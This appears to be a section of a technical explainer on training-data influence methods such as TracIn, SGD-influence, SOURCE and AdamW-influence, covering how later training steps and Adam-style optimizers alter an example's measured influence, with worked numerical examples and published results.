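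Noise in the retraining results is probably another reason. With 100 runs, each training example is present in about 70 and missing from about 30. If the loss on a query has a standard deviation of s between runs, the estimated effect of one training example has a standard error of about 0.22s. An outlier's effect on its own loss can be far larger than that, while the effect of one ordinary example on another is usually smaller. When the researchers split the 100 runs into two halves, the halves' rankings of influence between different examples agreed poorly. No method can agree well with rankings this noisy, so the low scores are weak evidence of which method is best for such pairs.

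Kokhlikyan and colleagues plan to use more runs and to measure the influence of groups of similar examples, which they expect to agree better with retraining.

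## How later training changes an example's effect

Even if TracIn estimated the loss change at every step perfectly, its scores would not show how the final model would differ if it had not been trained on a given example. Later training steps can shrink, enlarge or redirect the change that the example made to the parameters.

### The single-run removal effect

To see what the later steps do, we can replay a training run and leave the example z out of a single step t. The replay has the same initial parameters and the same minibatches in the same order, and only that one step is different. If the ordinary run ends at w_T and the replay ends at u_T, the single-run removal effect of z on the query z′ is

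ℓ(u_T, z′) − ℓ(w_T, z′)

A positive value means that using z at step t lowered the final loss on the query. If training used z in several epochs, each use has its own effect.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call this quantity "trajectory-specific leave-one-out" in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They argue that it suits people who want to know about one deployed model rather than the average result of a training algorithm. It also suits large language models, which are often trained on each text only once, so the order of the texts matters.

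Measuring the effect exactly would take a new replay for every example. Satoshi Hara, Atsushi Nitanda and Takanori Maehara derived an approximation in 2019, called SGD-influence. The derivation follows the gap between the two runs:

1. At step t, the ordinary run subtracts (ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(wₜ, z) from the parameters and the replay does not. The replay is therefore ahead by δ = (ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(wₜ, z).
2. At the next step, both runs use the same minibatch, but at slightly different parameters. Their average gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the minibatch's average loss.
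3. Each run subtracts its gradient times the step size η, so the gap becomes δ − ηHδ, or (I − ηH)δ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind.
4. The dot product of the final gap with the query's gradient at the end of training gives the change in loss.

The result is

removal effect ≈ (ηₜ/b) · ∇ℓ(w_T, z′)ᵀ P ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

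where P is the product of the matrices (I − ηₖHₖ) over the later steps k = t + 1, …, T − 1, with later steps on the left. For the same step, TracIn has

(ηₜ/b) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)ᵀ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

We can get TracIn's term from the SGD-influence formula by replacing P with the identity matrix, as if the gap stayed the same until the end of training, and taking the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end.

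### Fifty later steps

Along a direction where the loss has constant curvature a, each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηa. The table shows how much of the gap is left after 50 steps.

| η × a | Factor per step | Left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −0.02 | 1.02 | 269% |

TracIn gives an example full credit for its update, regardless of how later training changes the effect. In directions where the loss curves steeply upward, later examples pull the parameters back to where they would have been without the example. In flat directions, almost nothing pulls them back. Where the curvature is negative, the runs with and without the example move further apart.

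Since a gradient usually has components in both steep and flat directions, the gap also changes direction. Suppose the gap starts as (1, 1), and ηa is 0.1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. Suppose also that the query's gradient stays at (1, −0.5). The dot product is 0.5 at first, so the example looks like a proponent. After 50 steps the gap is (0.005, 0.95) and the dot product is −0.47. Leaving the example out would now lower the query's loss, so the example has become an opponent.

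Identical examples can get very different TracIn scores even when removing any one of them would have the same effect. In the earlier run, for example, the 20 training examples and the query all have the loss ½w², w starts at 1, and the step size is 0.1.

| Quantity | Example used first | Example used last |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss drop at the step | 0.095 | 0.0017 |
| TracIn | 0.100 | 0.0018 |
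| Single-run removal effect | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| SGD-influence | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

Every step multiplies w by 0.9, so leaving out any one step gives the same final w. The first step reduced the loss much more only because the loss was still high. Without it, the later steps would have made up nearly all of the difference. For the last step, the exact drop in loss equals the removal effect because no steps follow it.

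### An outlier seen early and one seen late

When z′ = z, the two gradients in the SGD-influence formula come from different points in training and have the matrix P between them, so self-influence is no longer a squared gradient length. It can be close to zero for an example with a large gradient, and it can be negative.

A one-parameter model predicts wx and starts at w = 0. It trains with a step size of 0.1 on 50 ordinary examples (x = 1, y = 0) and one outlier (x = 1, y = 2). If the outlier comes last, the ordinary examples leave w at 0 and the outlier then moves it to 0.2. If the outlier comes first, it also moves w to 0.2, but each of the 50 later steps multiplies w by 0.9, which leaves it at about 0.001.

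| Position of the outlier | TracIn self-influence | Single-run removal effect on itself |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Last | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In the first case the later steps have overwritten the outlier, and its self-influence score gives no sign of this.

How much of an early outlier's effect remains after later training depends on how much curvature the later examples create along the outlier's gradient. The effect of the outlier above disappeared because the ordinary examples depend on the same parameter and move it in the opposite direction, as correctly labelled images might counteract a mislabelled one. In the earlier linear model with two parameters, by contrast, 99 examples had the input (1, 0) and one had the input (0, 1). Training steps on the 99 never change the second parameter, so the unusual example's effect remains in full, however early it came.

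Timing matters less when training runs for several epochs, because the model trains on the outlier again in each epoch, and the effect of the most recent use has had the least time to fade. Timing matters most for models trained on each example only once.

### Fading influence

In real networks, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, tested how long influence scores remain useful as training continues. They used BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each model, the test had four steps:

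1. Take a checkpoint, choose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and compute the influence score of every pair at that checkpoint.
2. Continue training from the checkpoint as usual.
3. For each of the 32 training examples, continue training again with the same minibatches in the same order, but subtract a hundredth of that example's loss from the training loss at every step.
4. After each step, measure how much the loss on each test example differs between the two runs, and correlate the 512 differences with the scores.

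The researchers repeated the test nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and declined more slowly. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one did not improve the correlation for BERT, and neither did starting from a later checkpoint. The correlation fell more slowly when BERT was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

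This is a harder task than Pruthi and colleagues designed TracIn for, because the scores had to forecast training that had not happened yet, whereas TracIn normally adds up steps already taken. But the test shows that a gradient dot product from one point in training can become unrelated to the model's later behaviour.

Schioppa and colleagues attribute the fading to the growing distance between the two runs. In another experiment, they gave extra weight to 16 training examples and measured how far the parameters moved from those of the ordinary run. With a constant learning rate, TracIn's formula implies that this distance grows at most linearly with the number of steps. The measured distance instead grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly.

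Negative curvature makes this kind of growth possible. In the ResNet experiments, the most negative curvature was about −5. At a learning rate of 0.1, a gap in that direction would grow by half at every step as long as the curvature stayed the same. Over many steps, the directions in which the gap grows come to dominate those in which it shrinks.

Restoring the missing factor would not fully solve this problem. The SGD-influence formula uses the Hessian to describe how the gradients differ between runs, which works only while the runs are close together. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps. They therefore fine-tuned for at most 50 steps when using influence functions to correct a model's mistakes. One method was to relabel the strongest proponents of a wrong prediction and train on them. For BERT,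 this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but for ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

### Restoring the missing factor

We can compute SGD-influence backwards, starting with the query's gradient at the end of training and multiplying it by (I − ηₖHₖ) at each step back towards the first. At each step, a dot product with an example's gradient gives that example's score. One backward pass covers all the training examples, but only for one query. It needs the parameters from every step and a Hessian-vector product at each one. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done this exactly for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

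MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, also differentiates through the whole training run. It saves the training state at some steps and recomputes the others as needed, which makes the method feasible for larger models. The amount of computation still grows with the number of queries, because each requires its own backward pass.

Correcting only the query's gradient takes much less computation. The fast version of HYDRA, a method from 2021, takes that gradient at the end of training but leaves out the Hessians. In Bae and colleagues' test on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, HYDRA had a linear datamodeling score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for TracIn, so this correction alone brought no improvement.

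To compute data value embeddings, Wang and colleagues use each example's gradient g to approximate its curvature. Training on a later example then subtracts (η/b)(g · δ)g from the gap δ. This removes part of the gap if g and δ are similar, and changes nothing if they are at right angles. An early text about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence unless many more texts on the subject follow.

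The method saves a compressed gradient for every example during training. After training, it works backwards from the last step to calculate a vector for each example, called the data value embedding, which includes the effect of the later steps. An example's influence on any query is the dot product of this vector and the query's final gradient, so a new query doesn't require working backwards through the training steps again.

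The approximation is meant for cross-entropy loss and can fail with other losses. The one-parameter outlier example uses squared error, and its ordinary examples have very small gradients but a curvature of 1. Under the approximation, about 98% of the early outlier's effect would survive later training, but the true figure is 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the actual effects of removing each of 100 handwritten digits from a single training run. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the Spearman correlation was 0.82 when they left a digit out of the last epoch only, and 0.68 when they left it out of all ten. They did not include TracIn in this comparison. For a language model with 410 million parameters, their method processed about 668 examples per second after training, 16 times as many as LoGra. But it needed 171 GB of storage, although the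 model had trained on only 1% of the Pile, a large text collection.

In that language model, texts from roughly the first 2,000 steps had a very high influence on the final model. Influence was then low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end. Wang and colleagues explain that the first gradients are so much longer than the later ones that later training cannot cancel their effect. Texts from the middle of training have gradients of ordinary length and are followed by many similar texts. These estimates come from a formula for plain gradient descent, but the model was trained with AdamW, a mismatch that the next section examines. But a separate experiment supports the pattern. Selecting good training examples only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 brought 96% of the benefit of selecting them throughout.

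An example's effect on itself can also fade. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs and used a copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the query. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked higher than the original, because the model had trained on the original during the stretch of low influence. After the second and third epochs, the original was the most influential example. This is a single illustration, but it contradicts the common assumption that an example always affects itself most.

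The SOURCE method of Bae and colleagues divides training into a few segments, usually three, and treats the gradients, Hessian and step size η as constant within each. In a direction with curvature a, the fraction of a gap left after a segment of K steps is then about exp(−ηKa). With K = 50, this is 0.7% for ηa = 0.1 and 95% for ηa = 0.001, close to the exact figures above.

SOURCE also adds up the effects of using an example throughout a segment. If the example's gradient stays the same, its weight in each direction is (1 − exp(−ηKa))/a, divided by the number of training examples. The next table omits this division and compares the weight with those of TracIn and influence functions for 50 steps of size 0.1.

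| Direction | Curvature a | TracIn | SOURCE | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 5 | 4.88 | 100 |

In the steep direction, SOURCE gives the same weight as the influence function, and TracIn gives five times too much. In the flat direction, SOURCE gives nearly the same weight as TracIn. The influence function gives 20 times as much there because it assumes that training reached the optimum, which would take far more than 50 steps. This helps explain why TracIn predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did for models far from convergence. SOURCE did better than both on those models.

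SOURCE averages over the possible orders of the minibatches, so it does not require a record of when training used each example. It can therefore distinguish early segments from late ones, but not two positions within the same segment. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. A faster version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much, and lowered the score on FashionMNIST only from 0.46 to 0.42.

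SOURCE's segments also make it possible to study models trained in stages. Bae and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They asked how the first set affected the final model's predictions on 30-degree digits. SOURCE performed strongly compared with the other methods, including TracIn.

**Diff-In.** In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the gap between the two runs as the sum of its changes from one step to the next. They estimate each change from products of a Hessian and a gradient. To get such a product without computing the Hessian, they move the parameters slightly along the gradient, measure how much the loss gradient changes, and divide by the size of the movement. In practice they use five checkpoints. Scoring 12 million image-caption pairs took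 2% longer than with TracIn.

Diff-In's derivation is less convincing than that of SGD-influence. The published formula contains only these products, with no separate term for the example's own gradient at the step that used it. The gap starts with that gradient, so the main evidence for Diff-In is its experimental results.

### Measured against TracIn

Two sets of experiments compare TracIn with methods that account for later training steps. Bae and colleagues used a small network trained on FashionMNIST, and Tan and colleagues used a larger image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent. The table gives linear datamodeling scores, using one trained model per method.

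| Method | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| SGD-influence | – | 0.24 |
| Data value embeddings | – | 0.21 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | – |
| Diff-In | – | 0.27 |

All four methods that account for later steps did better than TracIn, but only SOURCE did much better. On CIFAR-100, SGD-influence improved on TracIn by only 0.05. Ignoring later steps is therefore not the only reason TracIn predicts retraining poorly. The evaluation score is based on removing large random groups of examples, while SGD-influence is designed for a small change to one run.

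Tan and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-100 model without individual examples. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.75 for Diff-In, 0.67 for SGD-influence and 0.63 for data value embeddings. They did not report a figure for TracIn, saying that it does not estimate this effect. They tested each method on the 30 examples it ranked highest, so the correlations come from different examples and are not strictly comparable.

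The later steps seem to matter less for finding wrong labels. Tan and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in several datasets, or the answers in the case of GSM8K's mathematics problems, and ranked the examples by self-influence. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels in the top 20% of each ranking.

| Dataset | TracIn | Data value embeddings | Diff-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
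| ImageNet | 46.4 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 86.1 |

Data value embeddings were within two points of TracIn on all three datasets, although they account for later training steps and TracIn does not. Diff-In found more wrong labels than TracIn, but its formula also differs in other ways, which may explain the gain. A score that records conflicts early in training may be enough to find wrong labels, since a label is wrong whether or not it still affects the final model.

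### The case for leaving the factor out

Schioppa and colleagues treat the missing factor as a flaw in TracIn's derivation. They point out that TracIn's formula is a sum over steps, so changing one step affects only one term, whereas in real training it would alter every later step. This objection is valid if the score is meant to predict the result of removing an example, but idealized influence only divides up the loss changes in the run that took place.

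Removal effects cannot be used to divide the total drop in a query's loss among the training examples. In the run with 20 identical examples, the query's loss fell by 0.493. The idealized influences add up to the full drop, but the 20 single-run removal effects add up to only 0.035, or 7% of it.

TracIn also records the overwriting of an early outlier, but in the scores of other examples. In the one-parameter model, the outlier's step lowered its own loss by 0.38, and the 50 ordinary steps then raised that loss by 0.378, which makes the ordinary examples opponents of the outlier. The net reduction is 0.002, so almost none of the outlier's effect remains. Self-influence includes only the 0.38 reduction. The outlier's loss at the end of training is enough to show whether the model still fits it. Here that loss is 1.998, compared with 2 at the start.

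This defence does not help people who use TracIn to decide what to delete, because their question depends on the later steps.

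## What changes when the model is trained with Adam

The formulas for TracIn and SGD-influence both assume that a training step subtracts the example's gradient, times a step size, from the parameters, as plain stochastic gradient descent does. But developers train most current language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which update the parameters differently. Switching back to plain gradient descent would satisfy this assumption, but Xia and colleagues found that it made instruction tuning significantly worse.

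### How Adam and AdamW move the parameters

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, using the gradients that parameter has received so far. If g is the parameter's entry in the minibatch gradient, a training step has four parts:

1. Update a running average of the gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. Update a running average of its square: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
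3. Correct both averages for having started at zero: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far
4. Move the parameter: w ← w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The default settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, with a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction ηλ at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

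Weight decay doesn't depend on which examples are in the minibatch, so the part of a loss change it causes can't be attributed to any example. It also shrinks the effects of earlier steps. With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay coefficient λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink a change to a parameter to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant doesn't change Adam's steps, because the constant cancels when m̂ is divided by √v̂. So if we multiply the loss by 10, Adam trains the same model and every loss drop becomes 10 times as large, but the TracIn self-influence scores become 100 times as large.

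We can repeat the earlier two-step run with Adam, using the same step size of 0.1 and otherwise default settings. The model starts at w = 0 and trains on A (x = 1, y = 2), then on B (x = 1, y = 0). The query is the same as A.

| Example used | Gradient | Movement under plain gradient descent | Movement under Adam | Exact drop in query loss under Adam | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
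| B | 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.063 | 0.118 | −0.019 |

TracIn is about twice the true drop for A and has the wrong sign for B. B's gradient pushes w down, but w rises at that step because the running average m still contains A's much larger gradient. If B's gradient had been zero, w would have risen by 0.067, so B contributed about −0.004 to the change in w. Idealized influence would attribute the whole step to B and classify it as a proponent.

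### Dividing by the root of v

The simplest correction keeps the TracIn formula but replaces the single step size η with η/√vᵢ for each parameter i. If gᵢ is an entry in the gradient of the training example z, the self-influence score becomes

Self(z) = Σ ηₜ Σ gᵢ²/√vᵢ, summed over the steps t that used z and over all parameters i

As before, minibatches add a factor of 1/b. Multiplying the loss by 10 now multiplies the scores by 10, as it should.

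Suppose a model has two parameters, an example's gradient is (3, 0.1), and √v is (3, 0.01). The gradient is then its usual size for the first parameter but ten times its usual size for the second.

| Term | First parameter | Second parameter | Second parameter's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| g² (plain TracIn) | 9 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| g²/√v (rescaled for Adam) | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| g²/v | 1 | 100 | 99% |

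Rescaling the scores for Adam can change how examples rank. A second example, with gradient (3.2, 0.001), has a higher plain score than the first (10.24 against 9.01) but a lower rescaled score (3.41 against 4).

The last row shows how an influence function might weight the same gradient. Kingma and Ba describe v̂ as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which researchers often use in place of the Hessian. Influence functions divide by the curvature, whereas Adam divides by the square root of v̂, so the rescaled score lies between TracIn and an influence function.

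### Momentum and the example's own effect on v

The rescaled formula counts an example's whole effect at the step that used it. Under Adam with β₁ = 0.9, only 10% of the example's gradient acts at that step, followed by 9% at the next, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. About half has acted after seven steps and 90% after 22. These shares add up to 100%, so the formula gives roughly the right total if the query's gradient and v change little over those steps. But it overstates the effect of an example used at the last training step by a factor of ten.

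The formula also treats v as fixed, although v depends on the example's own gradient. If a minibatch contains only one example, and its gradient for some parameter is ten times √v, then with β₂ = 0.999 it raises √v by about 5%. A gradient of 100 times √v more than triples √v, which cuts the example's own step by the same factor. The increase in v takes about 700 steps to fade by half, and meanwhile it slows that parameter's response to all other examples. Outliers, which self-influence is supposed to find, are the examples most likely to have such gradients. The effect is smaller in a large minibatch, because v depends on the average gradient.

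Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, measured how these delayed effects develop. They started two runs from the same state, gave them different gradients at one step, and trained both on the same minibatches afterward. A difference of ξ in the gradient changes m by exactly (1 − β₁)ξ and v by (1 − β₂)(2gξ + ξ²). These changes alter the parameter update at that step, and also later updates because m and v carry over. In simple models with quadratic losses, the effects of directly changing the parameters, m and v peaked about 6, 16 and 26 steps later, respectively.

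Liu and Li ranked gradient changes in two small image classifiers by their largest effect on the loss over the next 12 steps. The exact effect after one step had Spearman correlations of only 0.55 and 0.57 with this ranking. A calculation that tracked the parameters together with AdamW's m and v reached 0.89 and 0.76. So even a perfect one-step score misses much of a gradient's effect under AdamW. The experiment changed the gradients of whole minibatches, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for single examples.

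### The Adam correction in LESS

In *LESS*, Xia and colleagues use a fuller correction. For each training example z and checkpoint, they calculate the step that Adam would take if the next minibatch contained only z. They update the stored m and v with z's gradient and divide, which gives a vector Γ(z). The score is

Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(cᵢ, z′), Γ(cᵢ, z)), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

where ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that epoch. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) calls Γ a "preconditioned gradient". The query keeps its ordinary gradient, because the first-order change in its loss is still that gradient times the movement of the parameters. Only the movement depends on the optimizer.

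Γ includes the effect of z on v, but 90% of the weight in its running average of gradients goes to earlier steps. This old momentum can change the ranking of training examples when scores are cosines, because it changes the length of Γ by different proportions for different examples. If scores were plain dot products, it would add nearly the same amount to every example's score for a given query, so the ranking would hardly change.

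Old momentum is a bigger problem for self-influence. In the two-step run, Γ for B is −0.63 and B's gradient is 0.1, so their product is negative and B appears to be its own opponent. The step did raise the loss on B, from 0.005 to 0.013, but A's leftover gradient caused the rise. Measuring B's own contribution requires leaving out the momentum from earlier steps.

The correction also requires stored values of m and v, which depend on the data used before the checkpoint. Xia and colleagues take them from their warm-up run and acknowledge that this makes the method more circular. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the warm-up data matters by running *LESS* with six warm-up sets and the same pool, queries and scoring rule. Between pairs of warm-up sets, the top 500 examples overlapped by 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. After training on the chosen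 data, F1 scores on a question-answering test ranged from 57.35 to 62.57. Changing the warm-up data changes the checkpoints as well as m and v, so the test can't show how much of this variation comes from the Adam correction.

As Liu and colleagues explain, Adam treats each parameter separately, but random projection mixes the parameters together. We therefore have to convert a gradient into an Adam step before projecting it, as *LESS* does, and can't correct gradients that have already been projected.

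### AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues extended the correction to the later training steps. They studied how well attribution scores predict single-run removal effects, and divided the errors into three kinds:

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula doesn't match how training worked. It may assume the wrong optimizer, minibatches, data order or learning rates.
- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations, mainly the first-order approximation of how a small change spreads through later steps.
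- **System errors** come from rounding and from small variations in GPU calculations. They also affect the replayed runs used for comparison, and were relatively small.

A record of the run is enough to get the minibatches, data order and learning rates right, so Deng and colleagues concentrated on the optimizer. SGD-influence starts from the gap that the missing example leaves in the parameters. Under AdamW, removing an example also changes m and v, so a gap in the parameters alone doesn't represent its removal. Their method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient instead:

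1. At the step that used z, multiply z's share of the minibatch gradient by 1 − s. The ordinary run has s = 0, and s = 1 removes z.
2. Calculate how fast the parameters, m and v change as s increases from 0. If g is the minibatch gradient and q is z's share of it, m changes at the rate −(1 − β₁)q and v at the rate −2(1 − β₂)gq.
3. Follow all three changes through every later step. A change in the parameters alters the next gradient by the Hessian times that change. This alters m and v, which alter the parameters in turn.
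4. Take the dot product of the final change in the parameters with the query's gradient.

If the curvature, the weight decay and the change in v are negligible, the example's momentum shares simply add together. The result is the rescaled TracIn term, with the query's gradient taken at the end of training.

The method scores all the training examples in one backward pass through the training run. Like data value embeddings, it uses products of gradients in place of the Hessian. It needs about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence because it tracks three quantities instead of one. For larger models, Deng and colleagues averaged the scores from ten random subsets of the parameters.

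The experiments compared AdamW-influence with SGD-influence, not with TracIn itself. The language-model experiments removed each of 50 random training examples in turn, replayed the run and measured the loss on 256 other texts. The digit-classifier experiments removed 200 examples and used 500 test images. The table shows Spearman correlations between the influence scores and these removal effects at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model.

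| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.000001 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
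| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AdamW-influence did better than SGD-influence in every setting that used AdamW for training. The result reversed when the researchers trained the digit classifiers with plain stochastic gradient descent. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD-influence then had a correlation of 0.94 and AdamW-influence 0.45. The improvement therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

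Liu and colleagues tested AdamW-influence on larger models, trained for only 16 steps. When computed on subsets of the parameters, it had a correlation with single-run removal of 0.64 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.76 with the same kind of subsets and 0.84 with all the parameters. The method can therefore work on models of this size, but the comparison didn't include SGD-influence or TracIn, so it doesn't show how much the Adam correction helped.

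### Errors that remain after the correction

Matching the optimizer is far from enough at high learning rates. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001, it raised the correlation only from 0.08 to 0.21. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps. Its errors accumulate until training ends.

In the digit experiments, the error in the predicted parameter change grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. Among examples used very close to the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The GPT-2 results followed the same pattern. Doubling the number of 256-token training texts, which doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate but only from 0.81 to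 0.79 at the lowest.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without replaying the run. Let d be the estimated change in the parameters at some later step if z is removed. The new error at that step in parameter i is roughly proportional to

η · (‖d‖²/√v̂ᵢ + (Hd)ᵢ²/v̂ᵢ)

Adding up these errors over the remaining steps gives a proxy for the total. The first term comes from changes in the loss's curvature and would occur with any optimizer. The second arises because v depends on the squared gradient. In four tests on digit classifiers, with 4,992 training examples each, the proxy had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

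Both terms grow with the square of d, so doubling an example's effect roughly quadruples the error. The scores may therefore be least accurate, even relative to their size, for the examples with the largest estimated effects. But the tests covered only two small networks, and the proxy measures errors in the parameters, not in the loss.

These errors are a reason to look only a few steps ahead when choosing training data. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate example by its predicted effect K steps later and trained on the best-scoring half. On handwritten digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

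TracIn itself appears only in a similar test on Llama 3.2-1B, which measured perplexity (lower means better text prediction). When half the data was chosen after a complete training run, perplexity was 2.15 with TracIn and 1.96 with AdamW-influence. Part of that gap comes from AdamW-influence also accounting for later training steps. The comparison between SGD-influence and AdamW-influence is better evidence for the Adam correction. When each chose data during training, perplexity was 2.03 with SGD-influence and 1.89 with AdamW-influence.

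### Little or no difference on an 8-billion-parameter model

Kokhlikyan and colleagues came to a different conclusion when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with AdamW for their study of Z0-Inf. They adjusted TracIn for the optimizer in the same way as *LESS*, and report that this made "little or no difference". They give no separate figures for the two versions, so small improvements may have gone unreported. The experiments also differed in several other ways:

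| | Deng and colleagues | Kokhlikyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect to predict | Single-run removal | Subsample-and-retrain, 100 runs |
| Correction tested | SGD-influence to AdamW-influence | TracIn to TracIn with Adam steps |
| Gradients | Every training step | 10 to 15 checkpoints, one per epoch |
| Parameters | All layers, often a random subset | Last layer only |
| Largest model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |

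Subsample-and-retrain averages over many runs, so it is less sensitive to the state of m and v at any particular step. With 100 runs, its results are also too noisy to show a modest improvement in the scores. Single-run removal keeps everything else in the run constant, so small improvements are much easier to see.

The kind of influence also matters. Deng and colleagues measured effects on other texts, whereas the clearest results for Llama 3.1 8B were for self-influence. Rescaling can reverse the sign of a score between two examples. For the example with gradient (3, 0.1) and a query with gradient (0.1, −0.1), the plain dot product is 0.29 and the rescaled one is −0.9. The terms of self-influence are all positive, so rescaling can only change their relative weight. An outlier with large gradients throughout the network would rank high with or without rescaling.

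Using only the last layer probably weakened the correction further. Adam's rescaling matters most when √v differs greatly between parameters, and using a single layer leaves out the differences between layers. √v still varies within a language model's output layer, which has separate weights for each token, because the weights for rare tokens usually receive smaller gradients.

An adjustment like the one in *LESS* changes only the step that used the example, while AdamW-influence also changes how later steps shrink the example's effect. In a direction with curvature a, each SGD-influence step multiplies the gap between the runs with and without the example by 1 − ηa. Under Adam, ignoring momentum, the factor is closer to 1 − ηa/√v. With η = 0.00001, a = 100 and √v = 0.01, SGD-influence predicts that 95% of the gap remains after 48 steps, but under Adam less than 1% remains. TracIn leaves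 out the later steps, so adjusting it for Adam can't correct this error.

At such low learning rates, SGD-influence barely shrinks the gap, so it is close to a plain dot product with the query's final gradient. AdamW-influence would probably improve on TracIn by about as much as it improves on SGD-influence, although Deng and colleagues didn't report TracIn's correlation with removal effects.

Model size is the least convincing explanation, given the correlation of 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Training length is more plausible. OLMo-3 trained for 16 steps and Llama 3.2-1B for about 64, whereas Kokhlikyan and colleagues used scores from at least ten epochs on thousands of examples. Over that many steps, errors from the first-order approximation and from the gaps between checkpoints may outweigh any benefit from the correction.

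The two findings are therefore compatible. Matching the optimizer clearly helps predict the effect of removing an example from one step of a short run. It is still unclear whether it improves a self-influence ranking over a long run. A direct test would compute self-influence with and without rescaling, using all the layers of the same model, and compare both rankings with single-run removal and with subsample-and-retrain. Anyone who has saved v with the checkpoints can at least compute both rankings. If the same examples rank highest in both, the choice of formula doesn't affect which ones they inspect.
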